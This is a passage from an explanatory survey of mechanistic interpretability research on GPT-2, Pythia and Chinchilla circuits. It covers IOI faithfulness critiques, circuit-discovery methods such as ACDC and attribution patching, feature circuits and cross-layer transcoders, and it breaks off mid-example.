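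The sets that caused these failures mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. The failures may have occurred because some of the 118 heads outside the circuit, like the backup heads, compensate for particular kinds of damage. If so, the list of heads in the circuit depends on which kinds of damage researchers try.

Minimality guards against padding. For each part $v$, there should be some set $K$ for which

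$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large, which means that $v$ matters once $K$ is gone. Removing $v$ alone would be too strict a test, because redundant heads can cover for each other. Every part passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. The simpler circuit had just 13 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and the three less distinct heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the larger circuit's. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But the greedy search found about equally large failures in both circuits, so the additional heads had not fixed the worst failures.

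### What the score depends on

The 87% figure also depends on how the researchers measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small, reasonable changes to the method. Faithfulness fell when they used activity from single three-name sentences instead of averages, or when they ignored word positions. It rose when they averaged over more sentences and was higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause.

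Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads produced much higher scores, with a median well above 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections, which arguably makes this the fairest test of their hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model does, so the circuit omits something that reduces this advantage.

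The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave substantially higher scores, and that individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme values can arise when the model's logit difference is close to zero, because the percentage is calculated by dividing by it. But scores also vary widely among ordinary sentences, which means that the circuit matches the model on average partly because its errors in opposite directions cancel out.

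More recent figures show the same sensitivity. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the 26-head circuit at 0.96 with average replacement values but only 0.64 with values from single sentences. (They rescaled the measure so that an empty circuit scores zero.)

Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. Because ablating to an average keeps the information that a name should come next, Wang and colleagues' circuit explains only how the model chooses which name to output. A researcher who also wants to explain why the model outputs a name at all should ablate to zero, and may well find a different circuit. The original study's number is therefore not necessarily wrong, but it supports a narrower claim.

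Averages can also hide failures on particular sentences. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, looked for the sentences on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's. In the worst cases, the outputs differed far more than average, even though the sentences came from the original task. Some of these sentences had romantic settings, and others followed no obvious pattern.

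Asking instead which heads suffice to control the answer gives a much smaller circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) exchanged heads' outputs at the last position between prompts and searched for the smallest set that sufficed. With a threshold of 0.9, three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so the third head added far more than the heads' individual scores would suggest. This agrees with the earlier finding that altering S-inhibition outputs can reverse the model's preference. The other heads are still needed, because the name movers have to produce the chosen name.

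### Whether the backup heads switch on

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that "backup" heads, despite their name, don't switch on when another component is damaged. Removing a component entirely gives only one measurement, which can't distinguish a head that starts working after damage from one that was always responding in proportion to the component's signal.

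They therefore varied the signal gradually. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal activity, at $\lambda = -1$ it has its activity from a prompt with the opposite answer, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much a later part of the model contributes to the right answer at each dose. If that part responds proportionally, its contribution follows a straight line,

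$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

whereas a true backup would stay flat and then rise once the signal had fallen far enough. A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the later part contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

This fits the negative name movers well. They push down whatever the name movers push up, so they have less to push down when the name movers are gone. Ahmad and colleagues cite an earlier finding by McDougall and colleagues that a head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever word the model is currently predicting, which would have the same effect.

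The evidence for a general law is weaker, at least for this circuit. Three of the ten heads did not follow it, and most of the experiments used true-or-false questions in four larger open-weight models. In those models, 68 of the 81 units the intervention could reach fitted the law. Lines based on three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda had concluded that such compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. Even if the proportional account is right, it explains how the compensation works but not why training produced it.

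### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm should fail when both names occur twice, because step 2 would remove both and leave nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the opening that introduces both people and the part in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. In control sentences that mentioned "John" a third time instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the increase.

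Knowledge of the circuit had led to an effective attack, though the researchers admitted that someone could have found it without knowing about the circuit. The result also counts against the algorithm, because the model was still right more than three-quarters of the time on sentences for which the algorithm gives no answer.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such sentences. They found that it did *better* than the full model:

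| Average logit difference | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 3.484 | 3.119 | Not applicable |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The high scores came from the testing procedure. The original circuit includes duplicate token heads only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original task. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore erased the information that "Mary" had also occurred twice. The circuit detected only the repetition of "John", which was always the wrong answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after the label S2 for the second mention of the subject.

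Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it gives more than twice as much to "John".

To find out how the model handles these sentences, Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on them and found the same 26 heads. The only additions were connections from the repeated "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, ten for a second mention and another ten for a third. With these connections, the circuit recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference when "Mary" occurred twice and 79% when it occurred three times.

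This is good evidence that the heads have roles beyond the templates on which Wang and colleagues found them, although the new sentences closely resemble the old ones. The stated algorithm does less well because it cannot explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The choice seems to depend partly on the order of the names. Head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary". In the full model, heads 7.3 and 7.9 also concentrate on the second "John", which helps the model get the right answer, but Wang and colleagues had left this preference unexplained.

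### How often GPT-2 small is wrong

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) reports that GPT-2 small solves IOI 79.7% of the time and incorrectly describes this as within the range that Wang and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but the two numbers measure different things.

Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, counting a success whenever "Mary" had a higher logit than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model continue the text by always taking the most probable token, and counted a success only if the first word was "Mary". If the model writes "the" instead, it fails their test even if "Mary" has a much higher logit than "John". Since the right name has an average probability of only 49%, the success rate on this stricter test should be noticeably lower.

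The prompts also differed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 300 sentences with four templates and eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255, a success rate of about 93%. Across five random selections of prompts, the overall success rate ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better check on the original figure because they also compared only the two names. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 884 of their 100,000 sentences, an accuracy of 99.1%, so the original figure holds up by this measure.

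Moghadasi and Ghaderi also used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of the failures. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of "keys". But when they removed the feature, the success rate on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was a sign that the prompt contained the word "keys", but it didn't cause the failures, at least on its own.

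### The errors that the circuit leaves out

The model's rare errors are a demanding test of the circuit. A circuit that explains how the model chooses a name should choose the wrong name when the model does. An average score barely reflects this. The model is 99.1% accurate, so even a rule that always gives the right name would agree with it on that share of sentences while explaining none of its mistakes.

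Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the two cases separately. With average replacement values, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the remaining errors the circuit gave the correct answer, which made it a poor description of the model even though it did the task well. The gap persisted when the researchers compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, so it can't be explained simply by the errors being close calls that any small disturbance could reverse.

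They then searched for what was missing by adding heads at particular word positions. On 26,000 new sentences, the original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's 225 errors. An extended version with 63 additions reproduced 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions reproduced at most 41.3%. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose the same number of correct answers, reproduced only 20.4%. The added heads therefore contain information about which sentences the model will get wrong.

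The object being given is one source of these errors. In sentences with "gave a bone to", for instance, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". Such substitutions restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Much of the influence passes through the S-inhibition heads. Giving the original circuit only their altered signal reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. Separately, some first-layer heads change how "Mary" is represented, which makes it harder for the name movers to find.

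These results confirm that the model makes its choice in the S-inhibition heads and name movers, even when it chooses wrongly. They contradict the idea that the choice depends only on which name repeats. Neither the algorithm nor the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested includes a role for the object.

### The circuit as an answer key

Researchers now also use the published circuit to grade automated interpretability tools. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the heads of known circuits, and asked it to work out what each head does. For IOI in GPT-2 small they used 18 heads in six groups, the same number as in the published circuit without its eight backup heads. A second model compared the agent's descriptions with the published ones.

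The agent did fairly well across six such tasks, but Haklay and colleagues warn that the scores may be misleading. On at least one task, the underlying model showed signs of having memorised the published findings, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Some published descriptions were also incomplete or debatable, so an agent that disagrees with them may be right. Both problems are serious for a circuit as widely discussed as this one. An agent may report name movers in GPT-2 small only because it has read about them, and it would lose marks for reporting an influence from the object, even though Zhang and colleagues' experiments support that finding.

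## Other circuits in open models, and whether they hold at larger scale

Researchers soon applied path patching to other tasks that GPT-2 small can do. The circuits they traced by hand then served as tests for faster, automatic methods. But GPT-2 small is far smaller than commercial models, and its circuits are of wider interest only if larger models solve the same tasks in a similar way.

### Choosing a later year

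The sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" can be correctly completed with any two digits above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small gives these endings more probability than invalid ones. Across 10,000 sentences they generated in this form, the total probability of the valid years exceeded that of the invalid years by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

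The path patching experiments used a second version of each sentence in which the first year ended in "01". This makes almost every ending for the second year valid, so a component that receives its input from the altered sentence will also promote years that are too early for the original sentence.

The last four MLP layers (8 to 11) and one attention head, 9.1, had the largest direct effects on the output. MLP layers cannot read "32" from earlier in the sentence. The researchers traced further back and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8, that supply it. The heads in the circuit attend from the end of the sentence to the first year, and they mostly promote that year itself. MLP layers 9 and 10 then promote the years above it. Layer 11 promotes roughly the next fifty years, and layer 8 acts mainly through the later layers. The MLP layers make the comparison in this circuit, whereas the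 IOI circuit contained only attention heads.

Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentence only to the paths in this circuit, and the "01" sentence to the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two sentences, the score was −36.6%, meaning the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10 made almost no difference. No single neuron could make the comparison, because each one always raises or lowers the likelihood of the same years, and only the strength of the effect varies. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than. How the neurons use the first year is less clear. The model's representations of the years lie in numerical order, which would suit a comparison, but removing the dimensions that contain this order hardly affected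 performance.

The circuit also works on some other prompts. On its own, it recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on price ranges and 67.8% on rising lists of years. Adding one MLP layer and two heads raised recovery on the lists to 90.3%. But GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where doing so gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year. It relies on different components after "1732 is smaller than 17", where it predicts "32". Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. The MLP layers could have memorised which years are larger than each starting year.

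Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, also belong to the IOI circuit, where they are induction heads. Induction would be useful here too, because the prompt ends with "17", which was followed by "32" earlier in the sentence. An induction head should therefore attend to "32" and promote it. In the IOI circuit, later heads use the output of these two heads as a sign that a name is repeated. The overlap between the published circuits suggests that a head can contribute to two tasks by doing the same thing in both, while later components use its output differently. Exchanging the heads' outputs between the two tasks would test this better.

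### Testing every connection

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that studies like these follow a common routine. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which parts of the model to treat as units, and then patch connections one after another to see which they can remove. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery:

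1. Start with all the connections in the model, and choose a threshold $\tau$.
2. Beginning at the output, take one connection into the current component and replace its activity with activity from an altered prompt. Keep the replacements for all connections removed so far.
3. Compare the model's output with its normal output. If the replacement has increased the difference by less than $\tau$, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
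4. Repeat this for every connection into the component, then move to the next component back towards the input.

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of it, ACDC removes the connection $e$ when

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

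On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. A run on IOI kept nine heads, all from the published 26, and took eight minutes on one Nvidia A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the connections sometimes took several hours.

ACDC was better at avoiding irrelevant parts than at finding all the relevant ones. The nine heads did not include the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. When the algorithm is set to maximise the logit difference, it always discards these heads, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, it found them only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 connections and included several heads outside the published circuit. Some of these extra heads may belong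 in the circuit, since Zhang and colleagues later showed that the published version was missing parts.

ACDC's results also depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated connections inside the hand-made circuit from those outside it, over a range of thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.853 using KL divergence but 0.461 using the difference in probability between valid and invalid years. The run that found the 68 connections used the probability difference, so its success is weak evidence of how ACDC would do at other thresholds.

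Circuits identified by hand are an imperfect standard, so the researchers also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did badly when it replaced them with activations from altered inputs.

### Estimating the effect of a patch

ACDC reruns the model for every connection it tests, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Attribution patching avoids most of this work by estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient, which describes how quickly the output changes when an activation changes slightly. Neel Nanda began developing the method at Anthropic and later finished the write-up, *Attribution Patching*, independently.

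Let $m$ be the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference, and $a$ the activity of one component. The estimated effect of replacing its activity on the original prompt with its activity on the altered prompt is

$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{original}})^{T}\, \nabla_a m \,\big|_{a = a_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a component's activity is a single number, which the patch would lower from 3 to 1. If the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1. One backward pass computes the gradients for all components, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch. Nanda calculated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

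The formula assumes that the output changes linearly, which is more plausible for small changes than large ones. Nanda found the estimates decent for the output of a single head but bad for a whole residual stream. He recommends using the method to decide what to investigate with real patches. For that purpose, underestimating an important component does more harm than overestimating an unimportant one, because researchers may never return to the component they underestimated. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, identified two situations in which the method misses important components. They corrected for both and devised a way to put an upper limit on the probability that misses remain.

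In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to connections, ranked them by the size of their estimated effects, and kept the highest. They compared the resulting circuits with circuits that researchers had found by hand for IOI, greater-than and a task about documenting Python code. Their method beat ACDC on two of the three tasks.

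Surprisingly, it did so with poor estimates. On the Python task, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were about twice as large. A ranking based on inaccurate estimates can still be useful if the important connections come out near the top. Syed and colleagues got better results by using attribution patching first and then running ACDC on the remaining connections.

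The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Hanna and colleagues with a later refinement that takes gradients at several points between the original and altered activity. This reduces the error when the output changes nonlinearly with the activity. It takes more computation but produces more faithful circuits.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that studies of circuit-finding methods tend to use only one or two tasks and one or two models. An earlier benchmark used networks with hand-built circuits, so the correct circuit is known, but the tasks are relatively simple. *MIB* compares methods across a range of tasks and models.

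Most work on circuit discovery has used the same few tasks, partly because patching needs pairs of prompts that differ only in what is being studied, and such pairs are hard to construct from ordinary datasets. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for models with billions of parameters, provides templates that turn collections of questions and answers into suitable pairs. Testing on more tasks matters because researchers have developed several generations of methods on IOI and greater-than, and success on these tasks is weak evidence that a method will work on an unfamiliar behaviour.

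### Circuits made of features

All these methods can find which heads matter, but a person still has to work out what each head does. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from learned features rather than heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output, and kept the features and connections with the largest effects.

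The autoencoders missed 1–15% of the variance in the model's activity. Marks and colleagues kept the missing part in the circuit as error nodes, so the features and errors together still added up to the model's real activity. Attribution graphs also have error nodes.

They tested the method on agreement between subjects and verbs. For instance, the verb after "The athlete that the managers like" should be "does" rather than "do", to agree with "athlete". Across four kinds of sentence, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is not quite fair, because a single error node can contain a lot of information that no one can interpret. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

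For sentences like the one about the athlete, the researchers examined a circuit of 86 nodes and found two routes to the right verb. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundaries of the intervening clause help move this information to the end of that clause. The explanation is readable, but the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. Including more nodes would have made the circuit more faithful but harder to read.

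The most practical result came from editing a classifier that was supposed to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could do well by learning either one. Marks and colleagues found the features it used, had a person judge which were irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. They call this method SHIFT. They then tested the classifier on balanced data, where gender no longer revealed the profession:

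| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Best result with neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Ideal reference classifier | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The four groups are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. An accuracy of about 50% for gender is chance level, so the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. After SHIFT and retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as the reference, although the researchers had used no examples that separated gender from profession.

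This is strong evidence that the features had the effects their labels suggested. But the case is a favourable one, because people can easily recognise gender-related features. SHIFT requires someone to recognise the unintended signal in the circuit, though they don't need to know what it is in advance.

The experiment required training autoencoders, which took computing power. The researchers considered this training the main obstacle to studying larger models, but expected the obstacle to shrink as others published autoencoders for large open models. They published their own autoencoders and code.

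### The same tasks in larger Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues looked for the same circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every public checkpoint. This was feasible only because they could estimate the effects of patches from gradients. The four tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing "he" or "she" to match an earlier name.

Models of different sizes learned each task after seeing a similar amount of text. Most had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and could do greater-than immediately afterwards. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned IOI or just before. This timing makes it likely that the heads are responsible for the abilities, although the researchers did not intervene in training to confirm it. Larger models did not always learn faster, since those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters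 learned IOI at about the same pace as the one with 160 million.

Individual heads were less stable than the overall mechanism. During training, some heads partly or completely stopped performing their function, but the model continued to do the task. For IOI, Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm stayed the same even as the heads carrying it out changed, and that models of very different sizes used similar algorithms. Larger models generally had larger circuits. A researcher who knows the IOI circuit in one model therefore knows what kinds of heads to look for in another, but still has to find them.

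Even the same kind of head can have different effects in different models. GPT-2 small's negative name movers hinder the task, but the corresponding heads in Pythia help because they lower the score of the wrong name, the one that has occurred most often.

These results support generalising from small models to larger ones, within limits. All the models belong to one family, so they share a design and much the same training data. The researchers also chose tasks that even small models can do, so the results cannot show how larger models do things that small ones cannot.

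### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one such ability in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter research model whose weights the company has not released. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads (80 layers of 64), compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

The task was to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, with the letter A, B, C or D. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, barely better than guessing, but scored 32% when the researchers judged it by the text of the answers. The smaller model could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to letters. It also failed a test that needed no knowledge, in which it only had to pick the option that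 repeated a given word, so researchers could not have found this circuit by studying the smaller model.

Lieberum and colleagues multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much it raised the correct letter's logit relative to the other three. 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers patched in the outputs of all 45 from a second question with a different answer, the model recovered most of its normal performance on that second question. Techniques developed on small models therefore worked on a much larger one, at least for the last part of the circuit.

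Some of the 32 heads, which the researchers called correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and promote it. Each letter comes before the text of its answer, and a transformer can't pass information backwards, so the activity at a letter can't reflect whether the text after it is correct. Other heads seem to attend to the text of the right answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads then use this information to select the letter. The researchers had only preliminary evidence for this earlier part of the circuit.

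They next investigated what information the correct letter heads use to recognise the right letter. They reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without harming performance. In this space, the keys for the four letters formed separate clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. This suggested that the heads represent positions in a list, so that a query for "second item" would match the key at B.

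If so, the labels should not matter. The researchers tested this by changing the prompts and using the three-dimensional version of the heads. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between answers made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use a mixture of list position and the particular letters A to D, so "Nth item in a list" describes their behaviour fairly well on ordinary questions but does not predict it on unusual ones.

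The two components with the largest direct effects on the answer had much smaller effects when the researchers patched them individually and let the rest of the model respond. Later components may have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, but they did not establish this.

Two years before Anthropic published its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lieberum and colleagues showed that a developer could study circuits in a large closed model. They also found the work very labour-intensive. They traced mainly the end of one circuit, left out how the model identifies the correct answer, and treated each MLP layer as a single unit without examining the neurons or features inside it.

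## Attribution graphs: tracing features through a replacement model

Most of the circuits described so far reveal little about what happens inside MLP layers. Attribution graphs trace a model's computation through these layers, one learned feature at a time. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. They developed it largely on an unreleased 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. But they describe the method's core logic as essentially the same as that of an earlier study of open-weight models.

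### Replacing an MLP layer

Sparse autoencoders can identify the features present before and after an MLP layer, but they don't show how the layer turns one set into the other. Each feature is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron applies a non-linear function. Patching or gradients can measure the connection between two features on one prompt, but that connection may be different on another prompt.

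Suppose patching shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a feature after the MLP layer. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes has no effect on it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used this example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to explain why they replaced the layer.

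Their replacement is a transcoder, a wider network that receives the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it responds to $x$. It also has a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activity. Training minimises

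$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \|z(x)\|_1$$

where the first term is the prediction error and the second is a sparsity penalty like that of a sparse autoencoder. The two networks differ only in what they learn to output, since a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input.

Once a transcoder replaces each MLP layer, nothing non-linear separates one feature's output from the input of a feature in a later layer at the same token. The contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ is simply

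$$z_i(x)\,\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of the earlier feature and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of the later one. The activity $z_i(x)$ depends on the prompt, but the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt. If an attention head carries the information from another token, the contribution also depends on how much attention the head gives to that token. Dunefsky and colleagues took this attention as given.

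Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the vector of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate the feature most directly. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore guess, without reading any example sentences, that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

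To find a circuit, the researchers started from one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the process for each of those, keeping only the largest contributors. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on the smaller Pythia model, they could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features. Replacing the layer with a transcoder therefore didn't seem to make the features harder to interpret. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found transcoder features more interpretable than those from sparse autoencoders.

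### Features that write to many layers

Separate transcoders for every layer tend to produce long, repetitive circuits. In many models the residual stream grows larger from layer to layer, so early information fades unless later layers amplify it. Each layer's transcoder then learns its own version of the same feature. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features.

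They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to merge such repetitions. A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of the features there are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$ adds up the contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

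$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature that reads from layer 3 therefore has one decoder vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end of the model. Training minimises the total error across layers plus a penalty for activity,

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

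where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their activity.

On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the long path with features in layer 1 and reduced the average path length from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The researchers trained CLTs of several sizes. The largest ones gave these results:

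| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The CLT for the production model had three times as many features and used more of them at each token, but its error was still nearly twice as large.

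### Building a graph for one prompt

Substituting the CLT's estimates for all the MLP outputs creates a replacement model. Small errors in early layers change what later layers receive, so errors can build up. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues selected tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy cases. The replacement model's most likely token matched the original's for 50% of these tokens.

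The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, so a graph of it would be a poor guide to how the original works. The researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation statistics from the original model's run and adds a correction at each layer for what the CLT failed to reproduce, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes.

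The local replacement model's output on that prompt now exactly matches the original model's. This match isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the corrections would produce it even if the CLT were very bad. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it further away.

An attribution graph shows the connections in the local replacement model. It has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes for the corrections. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, since the CLT can't account for them. The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

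$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$, the virtual weight, is the amount that one unit of this activity adds to the target's input. The virtual weight sums over every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Because attention and normalisation are fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

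Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. A toy graph for this prompt could have three nodes: a "Michael Jordan" feature $J$, a "basketball" feature $B$, and the logit for "basketball". The graph's numbers are invented, and both features are at the same token for simplicity.

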